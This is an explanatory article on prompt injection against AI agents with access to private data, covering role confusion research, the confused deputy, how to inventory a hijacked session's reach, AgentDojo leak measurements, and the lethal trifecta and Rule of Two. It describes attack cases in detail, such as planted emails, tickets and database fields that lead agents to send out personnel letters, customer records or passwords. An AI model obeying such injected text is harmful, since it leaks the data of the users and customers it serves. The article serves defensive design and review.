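# Prompt injection in AI agents with access to sensitive data: what a hijacked session can reach and how isolation limits it

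## How text an agent reads can take over its session

An AI agent is a language model that works in steps and calls tools to read data or act. A tool is a function that, for example, queries a database, makes a web request or sends an email. The agent uses it with whatever permissions a user or developer has granted. Prompt injection is text that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions. The term dates from 2022, when most people who tried it were attacking a chatbot they were using themselves. Prompt injection can do more harm when an agent is connected to a mailbox or a customer database, because whoever controls the agent's next step can use its permissions, including to retrieve any data they cover.

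### The agent loop

Agents run in a loop, which *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes for OpenAI's coding agent. The software around the model, called the harness, assembles a prompt from the developer's instructions, the list of available tools and the user's request. It converts this text into tokens, integers that stand for pieces of text, and the model generates more tokens in reply. The reply is either a final answer or a request for a tool call. If it is a request, the harness runs the tool, appends the result to the prompt and sends the whole sequence back to the model. The loop repeats until the model answers without requesting a tool call, which can take hundreds of calls.

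The context window is all the text the model can use when it produces its next output. A session is one run of an agent, from a fresh context window to the end of the run, with the tools and credentials the agent holds. Anthropic's documentation for its Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, says that the context window does not reset between the steps of a session, so the developer's instructions, the tool definitions and every tool result accumulate. Near the size limit, the software replaces older messages with a summary. Resuming an old session restores its context. A hostile passage that the agent reads early in a session therefore normally remains in the context window during later steps, unless a summary drops it.

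Suppose an employee asks an agent to read the morning's mail and draft replies to anything urgent. The context window starts with the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), then the definitions of two tools, one for reading the inbox and one for sending mail, and then the employee's request. The model calls the inbox tool. The harness fetches three messages and adds them to the context window: a letter from the personnel department with the employee's salary and bank details, a note from a colleague, and an email from a stranger who knew only the employee's address. Part of the stranger's email is written to look like another request from the employee, and it asks the agent to send the personnel letter to an outside address.

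The stranger didn't need to break into anything, because anyone can send an email to the inbox. But the developer's rules, the employee's request, the bank details and the stranger's text now form one sequence of tokens, and the model computes its next step from all of it. If that step is a call to the send-mail tool with the letter in the body, the session is hijacked, meaning that the agent is following injected instructions. A hijacked session can reach everything in its context and everything its tools and credentials will return, so the stranger could get older mail too. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes the same attack, in which mail is forwarded to an inbox the attacker controls, in its guide to attacks on AI systems.

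### Why the model has no enforced line between instruction and data

Developers try to separate instructions from other text by having the harness wrap each part of the sequence in markers that give its role: system, user, the model's own reasoning, or tool result. They then train the model on an instruction hierarchy, an order of precedence among these roles that Wallace and colleagues proposed in 2024. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) gives the order as system above user, user above conversation history, and history above tool results. The stranger's request arrived in a tool result, so the model should always rank it below instructions from the system and the user.

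The markers, though, are tokens in the same sequence as everything else. An operating system blocks forbidden file access regardless of what the requesting program contains. There is no comparable check between a tool result and the model's next step, so the model follows the hierarchy only as reliably as its training has made it.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) examines how far role markers determine the role a model assigns to text. The researchers wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in each of five role markers, then trained a linear probe (a simple classifier) to tell from the model's internal activations which marker surrounded a given token. Because the passages were identical, the probe could learn only the marker's effect on the activations. They then ran the probe on a conversation it had never seen. With the correct markers in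 place, it assigned the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning. The average was 83% with all markers removed, and 85% with the whole conversation wrapped in user markers, which should have made every word register as user text.

The most important case for agents is text in a tool result that sounds like a user's request. Across four models and 200 real conversations, such text still had a 76–88% probability of being user text and never more than a 20% probability of being a tool result. Ye and colleagues named this effect role confusion. Inside the model, a passage's apparent source depends on how it sounds, and the marker for its source has little effect when the two conflict.

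They also tested whether this affects what an agent does. They put one fixed command to upload a secret file into 212 different framings and planted each in a web page that an agent had to summarise. Over 1,000 attempts, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where the probe rated the command least user-like and 70% where it rated the command most user-like. These figures are a poor guide to any particular deployment, since measured success rates vary widely with the model and the attacker's effort. The framings differ in more than perceived role, so the gradient alone does not prove that perceived role caused the difference, but two further results make that explanation more convincing. The relation held among framings that all claimed to come from the user. In a separate attack built on forged reasoning, a rewrite that kept the argument but removed the model's characteristic phrasing cut success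 from 61% to 10%.

The probes covered only four models, of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and the numbers may not hold for the largest current models. *Readable Before Actionable* (2026) complicates these results with evidence that two smaller models, Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, do represent the difference between instructions and data in some form. Probes could distinguish content presented as an instruction from the same content presented as data, with or without quotation marks, scoring about 0.92 against 0.51 for a baseline that had only the prompt's structure. But the example prompts set the role through the words around the content, and an attacker can write those words too.

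Training on the hierarchy also gives the attacker a new target. *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs* (2026) describes injections that exploit the hierarchy rather than try to override it. Text in a web page is structured so that the model processes it as a message from the user, and a model that ranks users above tools then gives that text the higher rank. The model doesn't always have to mistake the source of the text, because some harnesses themselves move untrusted text to a higher level when they rebuild the prompt, as *When Context Gets Root* (2026) documents.

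Even a model that knew exactly where each passage came from would have trouble separating instructions from data, because the same text can be either, depending on context. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* describes an email, returned by a tool, that is plain information in one context and an implied request to share project details in another. If the employee in the example had asked the agent to do whatever a colleague's email requested, the agent would have needed to follow instructions in a tool result to complete its task. A blanket rule against acting on retrieved text would make the agent safer but useless for much office work.

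### Why the database remedy does not carry over

Prompt injection is similar to an older attack called SQL injection. SQL is the language programs use to query databases, and a poorly written program inserts whatever a visitor types into a web form directly into the text of a query. A visitor who types a fragment of SQL can then get it executed, and may read or alter the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the query's structure and the visitor's input separately, so the database engine never interprets the input as a command.

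David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, warns security staff not to expect a fix for prompt injection like the one for SQL injection. That fix works because a database engine already handles commands and values differently, so programmers can enforce the separation. A language model processes all its input in the same way, by predicting the next token. Detecting injections, training the model to prefer its instructions, and marking retrieved text as data can all lower the odds of an attack, but they add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. David C therefore thinks prompt injection may never be fully mitigated as SQL injection can be.

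Ye and colleagues' argument concerns current models, and they leave open whether different training or design could produce role boundaries that survive inside the model. Someone who has to approve an agent this year cannot wait for the answer, so the practical course is to assume that some injections will succeed and ask what they could then do.

### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is either direct or indirect, depending on how the malicious text reaches the agent. *AgentVisor* (2026) defines direct injection as an attack in which the adversary acts as the user and submits the malicious instruction as a query, and indirect injection as one in which the user's query is harmless but the adversary has planted the instruction in a web page, an email or other content that the agent later reads.

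*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced and named indirect prompt injection. Researchers had previously assumed that the attacker was the person typing the prompt. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, an attacker with no access to the application can still give the model instructions through that text. They compared processing such text to executing arbitrary code, and demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on test applications they had built. They also described a scenario, then still partly hypothetical, in which a personal assistant reads an email containing instructions, looks up personal data and sends it out. Today's agents commonly have the tools to do all of this.

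Direct and indirect injection also differ in who is harmed. NIST notes that a third party mounts the indirect attack and that the primary user is often the victim. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) calls this an authority mismatch, because the outside source has no authority to direct the agent but its text does so anyway. The two kinds can overlap. Greshake and colleagues mention users who copy text from an attacker's website and paste it into a chatbot, so that the injection arrives in the user's own prompt although the user means no harm. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* avoids the distinction by using the term only for instructions from a third party, and compares the attack to phishing.

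### The confused deputy

When a stranger's text gets an agent to move a personnel letter the stranger has no right to see, the agent is what computer security calls a confused deputy. Hardy (1988) illustrated the pattern in *The Confused Deputy* with a "nearly true" story about a compiler at Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the file, and the billing records were lost.

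The compiler used its own authority over the billing file on behalf of a user who had none. Hardy concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and could not keep them apart. He proposed using capabilities, tokens that both identify a file and authorise its use. The compiler would then have written its statistics under its own authority, and the debugging output only under authority the user had given it.

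The email agent is in the same position as the compiler. Its credential opens the whole mailbox, and the mail server can verify the credential but not whose wishes a request serves. The agent's case is worse, though. Hardy could specify which authority each of the compiler's writes should use because its code was fixed, but an agent works out its next step from the text in front of it, including the stranger's. It therefore cannot reliably declare on whose behalf it is acting, which is why David C calls language models "inherently confusable".

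Common software does little by default to catch the resulting call. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which developers use to connect models to tools. All three let developers limit which tools an agent has, but by default none checks the values in a call against a policy before running it. In a test with a mock merchant system, LangChain's default path carried out a call that redirected payouts to an attacker's account, because the tool existed and the account number was well formed. The audit is one researcher's work, published alongside a control he designed. It covers default settings, and developers can add the missing check themselves.

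### What the attacker can do, and which attackers this leaves out

Research on indirect injection describes the attacker in broadly similar terms. In *CounterSteer* (2026), the attacker controls only the content that reaches the model through tool results, and has no control over the system prompt, the user's messages, the tool definitions or the servers. Mellafe Zuvic describes this as control over "content, not code". *IterInject* (2026) limits the attacker to a single source, such as one email or one web page, but lets the attacker watch the agent's visible behaviour and revise the text. This is a sensible way to avoid judging a defence only by the first attempt against it. Untrusted content is any text that someone other than the user or developer could have written or altered, including messages in a shared chat. In one attack in *LivePI* (2026), a member of a WhatsApp group openly asks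 the agent for a cryptocurrency transfer that its owner never authorised.

The attacker wants to extract data or trigger actions, and neither requires a suspicious tool. *AttriGuard* (2026) distinguishes attacks that need an extra tool from attacks that only change the arguments of a call the task already requires, such as a summarise-and-publish job that ends up publishing the attacker's text. An agent that drafts and sends replies needs its send-mail tool, so removing every tool the task does not need would still leave the attacker's best route for sending data out. An injection can steal data only if it reaches private data and has a way to send it out. NIST lists another goal, making the system unusable, which calls for other defences.

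This threat model excludes a malicious user who attacks through the prompt, a thief with the user's password, an intruder on the servers, anyone who writes a malicious tool, and anyone who can inspect or alter the model's weights. It also excludes an agent that exceeds its task with no attacker involved. Some of the same controls still help. Mellafe Zuvic observes that a model with a planted backdoor and a model under injection both propose a tool call, and a check outside the model can refuse that call regardless of which one produced it.

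Developers have to enforce limits in the code and infrastructure around the model, where injected text cannot change them, if those limits are to hold during a hijacking. They can do this at four levels. Session isolation gives each user or task its own context window and credentials, so that text planted in one session does not carry over into another. File and network isolation runs the agent in a sandbox, an environment that restricts files, processes and connections through controls outside the model. Data isolation gives the session only the records its task requires, often through a scoped credential, which is an access token that works only for specific records or actions. Context isolation keeps untrusted content and private data in separate context windows, and ordinary code controls what may pass between them.

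## Listing what a hijacked session can read

How much isolation an agent needs depends first on what a hijacked session could read, which is usually much more than the task requires. For example, an agent that summarises one invoice may have a credential for the whole mailbox.

### Why the agent's permissions become the attacker's

A service that receives a tool call, like the mail server in the earlier example, can verify the attached credential. It can't tell whose idea the call was, because the request carries no record of the text that prompted it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources on how agents get permission to act, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) note that a service's own access check often identifies only the credential holder. A valid token shows that the request came from a known agent, but not that it fits the user's task.

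*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) summarises the general problem as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." In one example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the job was read-only. The finance agent holds a valid credential, so the payment goes through. The payment service can identify the caller but cannot detect that text in an email led the agent to exceed what the user had delegated.

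David C concludes that an injection can do whatever damage an attacker could do with direct access to the tools. To find the worst case, a reviewer can therefore ignore the model and ask what a stranger could read with the session's tools and credentials.

A 2025 demonstration shows how a session can read more than the developer intended. Supabase hosts databases and offers a connector that lets agents query them through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to tools. A team at General Analysis constructed a scenario in which a developer asks a coding assistant to list the latest support tickets. The database had row-level security, which limits the rows each user may see, but Willison (2025) reports that the assistant used a credential that bypassed it. The assistant also read messages that customers had written. Supabase's *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers*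 (2025) says that planted instructions told the assistant to pull private data and write it into a text field that the attacker could see. Nobody reported a theft of real customer data.

The agent's credential can exceed the user's rights even when no outsider is involved. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an agent for everyone's salary. The employee can't access the personnel database, but the agent can, for administrative work, and it answers. This is the same confused deputy problem, but the request comes from an employee instead of a stranger. An inventory based on what the user is allowed to see would leave out the salaries.

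### Defining reach

Reach is everything a hijacked session can read. It changes as the session runs, so the definition has to refer to a particular step. Let *C*(*t*) be the contents of the context window at step *t*, and *K*(*t*) the credentials available to the session by then. Let *F*(*K*) be everything that permitted tool calls will return with those credentials. Then the reach is

*R*(*t*) = *C*(*t*) ∪ *F*(*K*(*t*))

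where ∪ combines the two sets and counts an item that belongs to both only once.

Some of the data may itself be a credential, which extends the reach. A reviewer therefore lists everything in *R*, searches it for passwords, keys and tokens, adds those to *K*, lists what they open, and repeats the process until a pass finds no new credentials. Suppose a coding agent may read one project folder. A settings file in the folder contains a database password, and a table in that database contains the key to a cloud storage account. A hijacked session could then read the folder, the database and the storage account, although the developer granted access only to the folder.

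Attackers have reason to look for such chains. SecurityWeek reported on a technique from the security company Zenity in which malicious tickets in Jira, a ticket tracker, instruct a connected coding agent to collect credentials and send them to the attacker.

An attacker can use a stolen credential from outside the session. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) explains that anyone who holds an ordinary token can exercise every privilege it carries. *Delegation Without Trust* lists as a separate threat an attacker copying a token out of an agent and replaying it from somewhere else. So even if a developer blocks the agent's own connection to the database, an attacker can still use the password in the settings file unless the database also refuses connections from outside.

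A session's reach is an upper limit on what an attacker can obtain, because the attacker also needs the injection to work and a way to get the data out. The reviewer has less control over those two conditions than over the credentials, and can work out the limit before anyone has measured a success rate.

### How the order of reading changes exposure

Suppose an agent loads a payslip, a contract, a contact list and a calendar in steps 1 to 4, then opens a web page containing an injection at step 5. The four private items are already in the context window, so the model can copy them into its next message without reading them again, and no access check will run. From step 6 onwards, the model can also call its tools, which exposes everything they return.

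These two parts of the reach need different remedies. David C describes a rule that Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista arrived at in an online discussion: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. If the harness applied the rule at step 5, the agent would lose access to the mailbox and calendar before the injection could use it, but the payslip would still be in the context window. To protect the payslip, the developer would have had to keep it out of the context window or start a fresh one before the agent opened the page.

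Loading the private data last helps only if something else changes between the two readings, for example if code outside the model restricts the tools. If the agent opens the web page at step 1, the context window contains nothing private when the injection arrives. But the injected text is still there at step 2, when the agent loads the payslip because the user's task calls for it. The attacker gets the payslip without having to request it, and can still request everything else the agent can read.

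*AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested a restriction of this kind. Before reading any untrusted content, the agent chose the tools the user's task required, and it could then use only those. The attack success rate against GPT-4o fell to 7.5%, mainly because many tasks only needed to read data, while the attacks needed to send or change something. In 17% of the test cases, though, the tools the task required were also sufficient for the attack.

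The same researchers describe a weakness they did not test. If a user gives an agent several tasks in a row without clearing the context window, an injection can tell the agent to wait until a later task brings the right tools. A reviewer of a long-running assistant should therefore list every tool and permission the assistant might receive before the session ends. For example, a web page the agent reads in the morning, when it has only a browser, could affect what it does with the payroll system that afternoon.

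### Drawing up the inventory

*Agents That Know Too Much* (Lahjouji and Colaco, 2026) sorts the data that agents touch into six groups: databases, files, searchable document collections, tools and outside services, memory, and messages between agents. For each group, it names the smallest unit whose disclosure would violate someone's privacy, such as a database row, a passage of a document or a stored fact. A reviewer can count these units to measure how much a hijacked session can read. The table below organizes similar data by where a reviewer would look for it.

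| Where to look | What to record | In context or fetchable |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Standing instructions, and any keys, internal addresses or personal details that a developer included | In context from the start |
| Conversation | The user's messages and attachments, and all earlier tool results | In context |
| Retrieved documents | Passages the agent has retrieved, and the full collection behind the search tool | Retrieved passages in context, the rest fetchable |
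| Files | Every file that the agent's process can open | Fetchable, and in context once the agent opens them |
| Environment variables | Settings that the process inherited at launch, which often include keys | Fetchable if the agent can run commands |
| Tokens | Each credential, what it covers and when it expires | Usually held by the harness and usable through tools |
| Memory | Notes from earlier sessions, and whose data they contain | Loaded notes in context, the rest fetchable |
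| Connected accounts | Mail, calendars, customer systems and other agents | Fetchable |

The last column matters because fetchable items and items already in context need different treatment. Narrowing the credential or removing the tool can protect a fetchable item until the session fetches it. An item in context is already exposed, and the model can read it again without a tool call, so an access log will contain only the original, legitimate read.

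Reviewers are most likely to undercount files. A database usually has rules about who may see which rows, but Lahjouji and Colaco observe that file data usually has no access rules of its own, so an agent can read in full any file it can open. An agent that needs one spreadsheet from a shared folder can read the whole folder. In databases, the names of tables and columns can also be sensitive because they reveal what an organisation records about people, and a session can disclose them without returning any rows.

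Environment variables are easy to miss because they appear in neither the prompt nor the list of tools. They are named values that an operating system passes to a program when it starts, and developers often use them to supply passwords and keys. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) describes coding agents whose commands inherit credentials in this way and all run under a single identity. One session can then read secrets, run commands and open network connections. The keys are not in the context window at first, but the agent can print them there with a single command.

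For each token, it matters whether the session can only use it or can also read it. If the harness attaches a token to requests outside the model's view, a hijacked session can use the token only while the session lasts. If the token is in a file or an environment variable, the session can copy it, and the attacker can keep using it after the session ends. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends that agents hold no long-lived secrets and get a short-lived credential for each operation from a separate service. Surapani and colleagues add that a token often remains valid after its intended task ends, so the inventory should list each token's expiry time next to the expected length of the task.

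Memory carries data from one run to the next. Lahjouji and Colaco cite attacks in which crafted inputs made an agent reveal other users' stored records. Notes in memory may also reveal more than the official records, because an agent can write down anything a customer mentioned.

When an agent uses connected accounts, its tools may reach more data than their names suggest. A function that looks up one customer may accept any customer number, and a search function may return everything when given an empty query. A reviewer can check the credential's settings in the connected service to see what data it gives access to, then confirm this by running the broadest possible query with the session's own credential on a test copy of the data.

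A complete list can still understate the exposure, because combined items can reveal facts that none of them contains. Surapani and colleagues mention a personal assistant that has access to a calendar, locations, email and contacts, and could infer relationships that no single source discloses. They compare this to a long-known problem with statistical databases, where a series of harmless queries can expose one person. Where several sources describe the same people, the inventory should note what someone could infer by combining them.

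### The reach of an invented support desk

In this invented example, a company uses an agent to answer customer support tickets, one ticket per session. The agent has four tools, which let it read the ticket, look up a customer record, search a shared memory and send a reply. The agent's credential can read the records of all 40,000 customers. The shared memory contains 200 notes that the agent wrote while working on other tickets. An attacker poses as a customer and puts an injection in the text of a ticket.

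To answer the ticket, the agent needs the ticket itself, one customer record and perhaps a few of the notes. Suppose it has just looked up that record. Its context window contains the system prompt, the ticket and the record. Its tools will return any of the 40,000 records and any of the 200 notes. The record in context is also one of the 40,000, so it counts once:

40,000 records + 200 notes = 40,200 private items

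The hijacked session can also read the system prompt and any secrets in it. The task needed only one customer's record, so access to the other 39,999 puts those customers at risk without helping the one whose ticket the agent is answering. If one of the notes contained a working password for the billing system, the billing system would belong on the list too.

It would be hard to extract all 40,000 customer records in one session. At 200 tokens each, they would come to 8 million tokens, eight times the capacity of a one-million-token context window. If the look-up tool returned one record per call, the attacker would need 40,000 calls, and someone might notice. But the attacker may want only one record, such as the home address of a former partner. Limiting the number of calls reduces how much an attacker can take, but the attacker could still look up any customer.

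Zenity's *AgentFlayer* describes an attack on a replica of a customer-service agent that McKinsey had built with Microsoft's Copilot Studio. The agent needed customer data to fill in missing details before it forwarded a request to the right employee. Zenity connected its replica to Salesforce, a system for customer records, and then used an injection to direct the record-fetching tool at the whole database. CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* reports that the agent returned complete records from a Salesforce test environment, and that Microsoft has confirmed the injection no longer works. But blocking one injection doesn't reduce the data the tool can reach. Zenity sells security products for such agents and had reason to choose a dramatic example.

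### How much a banking agent leaked

Reach shows what an attacker could obtain, but researchers have to run attacks to find out what agents actually give away. Many use AgentDojo, a test environment that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. It simulates an office workspace, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank, all with invented data. The first version had 97 user tasks, such as paying a bill or summarising appointments, and 27 attacker goals, such as forwarding an emailed security code. Its creators paired every user task with every attacker goal in the same setting, which gave 629 test cases. By June 2026, AgentDojo had over 900 test cases, according to *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026).

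Each test case runs the agent on the user's task with an injection planted in the data it will read. Ordinary code then checks the simulated environment to see whether, for example, an email went to the attacker. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using another language model to judge the outcome because an injection that fooled the agent might also fool the judge. AgentDojo reports how often the agent completes its task without an attack, how often it does so under attack, and how often the attacker's goal succeeds. Interpreting the attacker's success rate requires knowing how often the agent completes its task without an attack, since attacks failed on some of the weaker models in 2024 only because those models were not capable enough to carry them out.

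AgentDojo's original attacks did not fully cover the situation at step 5, when private data is already in the context window. Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) note in *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents* that AgentDojo's leak scenarios were limited to data that arrived through the tools the attacker controlled, such as a security code in an email. They wanted to know whether an injection could also extract what the agent had seen earlier in its task.

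They used AgentDojo's banking setting, which has 11 tools and 16 user tasks. The attacker could put any text into the data that the agent read and knew how the retrieval system worked, but could not change the system prompt or the user's request. Each injection told the agent to email personal data to an outside address. The four variants differed in the data they requested:

- account balance and address
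- account balance and password
- account balance, password and address
- password only

The researchers ran all four against every task on six models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama-3 70B and Llama-4 17B. These models date from 2023 to early 2025, so the results are not an estimate for current agents.

On average, the attack succeeded about 20% of the time against most models and about 40% against Llama-4, but the rates varied widely between variants. When the attacker requested the balance and address, Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked data in 93% of cases and Llama-4 in 55%. When the attacker requested only the password, the attack never succeeded against any model except Llama-4.

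The result changed when the injection requested the password along with other data. The researchers had counted an attack as successful if any of the requested data leaked, so they also counted password leaks separately. When the injection requested the password and one other item, GPT-3.5 Turbo disclosed the password in 3 of the 16 tasks (18.75%) and Llama-4 in 2 (12.5%). The other models sometimes sent the balance but withheld the password. When the injection requested the password and two other items, most of the models leaked the password at least occasionally, including some that had never disclosed it when it was requested alone. Tests with other highly sensitive data, such as passport and card numbers, showed a similar pattern.

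Sixteen tasks are a small sample of what people do with a bank, so Alizadeh and colleagues used language models to help write another 32. The full set of 48 involved more than 30 types of personal data. Leaks were more common on the larger set for GPT-4o, the only model tested on it. Its attack success rate was 7.8% on the original 16 tasks and 11.4% on all 48, according to the detailed results. The researchers also report an average of around 15% for the larger set, which isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20% because that figure included less resistant models.

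The attack's success also depended on the user's task. Attacks succeeded most often when the user wanted account information, a change to profile or login details, or help with security alerts, and less often for payments and questions about past transactions. The researchers attribute this to tasks that extract data or deal with authorisation having much the same structure as the attack. An agent that has just looked up a balance for the user needs only one more step to email it to someone else. Support agents like the invented one spend most of their time on such look-ups.

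The extra tasks also showed the limits of AgentDojo's built-in defences. Two of these defences stopped every leak on the original 16 tasks: a classifier that scans tool results for injections, and a method that repeats the user's request after each tool call. On all 48 tasks, the repeated request let through 7.3% of attacks and the classifier 1.5%, and GPT-4o completed fewer than half of its ordinary tasks with the classifier on. Restricting the tools in advance reduced leaks to 1.0% without reducing the number of completed tasks, but it only works when the attack needs a tool that the user's task does not.

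The study's methods may have inflated or lowered the rates. In the tests with other sensitive data, the published check counts a value as leaked if it appears in the agent's output or tool calls, so some of those leaks may have gone only to the user's screen. But the attacks used stock phrasing that the researchers did not adapt to each model, and a determined attacker would try more than one version. The tasks were also fairly short. *StepGuard* (2026) uses a newer benchmark, AgentDyn, with longer workflows in shopping, software development and daily life, where an agent may have accumulated much more data by the time it reads an injection.

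### Why a model's reluctance is not a boundary

Passwords belong on the inventory even though most of the models refused to hand one over when the injection requested nothing else. Newer models may refuse more consistently, but the refusals depended on how the attacker made the request, and the attacker can keep changing it.

The models were also inconsistent about what they treated as sensitive. Alizadeh and colleagues noticed that the models were particularly cautious around the word "password", which the researchers attribute to safety training, but readily disclosed balances and home addresses. Safety training can teach a model that passwords are secret, but a company's most damaging secret may be a supplier's name or a date in a calendar, which looks like any other text. Even a model that never reveals passwords might use one in a hijacked session to read a database, if it has found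 the password and has a tool that can log in.

Instructions from the developer have the same weakness. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* describes an agent that violated its core instruction after an injection and disclosed several customers' records. Tenable, like Zenity, sells security products, but its result is to be expected when the rule and the injection are both text in the same context window.

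A model complies only some of the time, and Surapani and colleagues give two more reasons why it cannot be the only thing that enforces a limit: nobody can verify its behaviour against all possible inputs, and it leaves no record that a policy decision took place. They still think the training is worthwhile as a first filter, because it leaves fewer bad requests for the outer checks to catch.

How well that filter works also depends on which model the company uses. In a 2026 comparison of 27 models, Mellafe Zuvic reports that flagship models attempted the attacker's unauthorised action in 18.9% of cases on average, and cheaper models in 60.3%. If the support desk switched to a cheaper model, its agent might become about three times as likely to follow an injected instruction, while its credential would still give access to the same 40,000 records.

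## Finding where attacker text enters and data can leave

The support desk's credential gives access to 40,000 customer records, but an attacker can steal one only if the attacker's text reaches the agent and a later action by the agent puts the record where the attacker can see it. After taking the inventory, a reviewer lists the entry points, where untrusted content gets into the context window, and the exits, where data can leave. The reviewer then looks for a path from an entry point to an exit that involves private data.

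### From source to sink

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this method, source-sink analysis, as a traditional security technique that the company now applies to ChatGPT. A source is anything that lets an attacker influence the system. A sink is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context, such as sending information to a third party, following a link or using a tool. Sinks include every route by which data can leave, as well as actions that do harm without disclosing anything, such as deleting a mailbox on an attacker's instruction.

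To steal data, an attacker needs untrusted content, private data and an exit, meaning a way to send data out, in the same session. The content and the data can arrive in either order, so for each exit the reviewer checks whether the context window could contain both by the time the agent uses that exit. If so, there is a path for data theft. Some tools need a stricter check because they can move data without it entering the context window. A shell command, for example, can read a file and upload it in one step, so the reviewer counts everything the command can read as exposed.

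Attacker text can enter the support desk through the ticket, through any fields in the customer records that customers fill in themselves, such as a display name or a delivery note, and through the shared notes, which the agent wrote while reading other people's tickets. Data can leave only through the reply. The developer may well have restricted replies to the person who opened the ticket, but that doesn't help here because that person is the attacker.

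### What each new connection adds

Suppose the company gives the support agent a tool that fetches web pages, so that it can check delivery times on a courier's site. Web pages are a new entry point. The tool is also a new exit, because the agent can write a customer's details into the address it requests, and the web server can record that address. The reviewer previously had three pairs of entry point and exit to check (3 × 1) and now has eight (4 × 2). If the company then connects a shared mailbox that the agent can read and send from, there are fifteen pairs (5 × 3), and a hijacked session can also read every message in the mailbox. The reviewer has to check each pair, although some will turn out to be unusable.

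In *Zero risk isn't the job*, a guide for security chiefs, Anthropic says that for many organisations the most likely threat from agents is a data leak caused by someone connecting separate systems through a personal agent without enough oversight. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, blames part of the problem on the Model Context Protocol, which encourages users to combine tools from different suppliers. A supplier can close a path for data leaks inside its own product but can't control what happens when a user adds someone else's tool.

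A single connector can also take in attacker text, reach private data, and send that data out. GitHub's official connector could read issues filed by anyone on a public project, open the user's private projects, and propose changes that the public could see. The Supabase connector described earlier had the same combination, and data could leave through a field in the support ticket. Supabase recommends a read-only setting, which removes that exit by preventing the agent from writing to the database.

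### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Developers can use Willison's "lethal trifecta", published in June 2025, to check early on whether a design is dangerous, without first tracing every path. The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate externally. An agent that combines all three lets an attacker steal the data. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such theft since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Amazon Q. The vendors promptly fixed almost all of them, usually by blocking the route by which data could leave.

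The trifecta covers only theft. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), published on 31 October, extends the idea to other damage. It also borrows from a 2019 guideline for Chromium, the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, under which code should combine no more than two of untrustworthy inputs, an unsafe programming language and high privilege. Meta defines three properties of an agent:

- **A:** it can process untrustworthy inputs.
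- **B:** it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change state or communicate externally.

Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have at most two of these three properties within a session. If a task needs all three and the agent can't start a fresh context window partway through, the agent should not run autonomously and needs a person's approval or another reliable check.

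Meta illustrates the choice with an invented assistant, Email-Bot, that receives a spam message containing instructions to forward the user's inbox. Each configuration is named after the two properties the agent keeps.

| Configuration | How Email-Bot would work | What the protection depends on |
|---|---|---|
| BC | It reads mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends | No trusted sender forwards hostile text or loses control of an account |
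| AC | It reads and sends any mail, but in a test environment with no sensitive data | The environment, including the user's own request, contains nothing worth stealing |
| AB | It reads everything, but sends only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft | The person notices a bad draft, and nobody else can learn what a trusted recipient gets |

An agent can also change configuration during a session. In Meta's example, it starts in AC, browsing the internet with no access to internal systems. It then makes a one-way switch, gaining access to those systems and losing the ability to communicate. Any injection it picked up while browsing is still in the context window when the private data arrives, but the agent can no longer send that data anywhere. If the developer turned communication back on later in the session, the injection could make the agent send the data out.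 Meta describes the switch as disabling communication, but property C also includes changing state. By the rule's logic, the agent should also lose the ability to alter the internal systems, because the injection could otherwise make it damage them.

### Objections to the rule

Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because it covered harms that the trifecta left out, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every combination of two properties "safe". He argued that untrusted input together with the power to change state can be harmful even when the agent has no access to private data. For example, an agent might maintain a company's public installation guide and read suggestions from strangers. It has no secrets to leak, but an injection could make it replace a download address with a malicious one.

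Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes any sensitive system, whether or not it contains private data. An agent without B may freely write to and communicate with other systems, but only ones that don't matter to the user's security, for instance inside a tight sandbox. Meta also changed the label from "safe" to "lower risk".

Ayzenberg counts the installation guide as a sensitive system, so the agent in the example has all three properties. This answers the objection but makes the rule harder to apply. To check for property B, a reviewer has to list both the data the agent can read and every system where a bad write would do serious harm. A developer who skims "sensitive systems or private data" and thinks only of the data will classify the agent as AC and let it run unsupervised.

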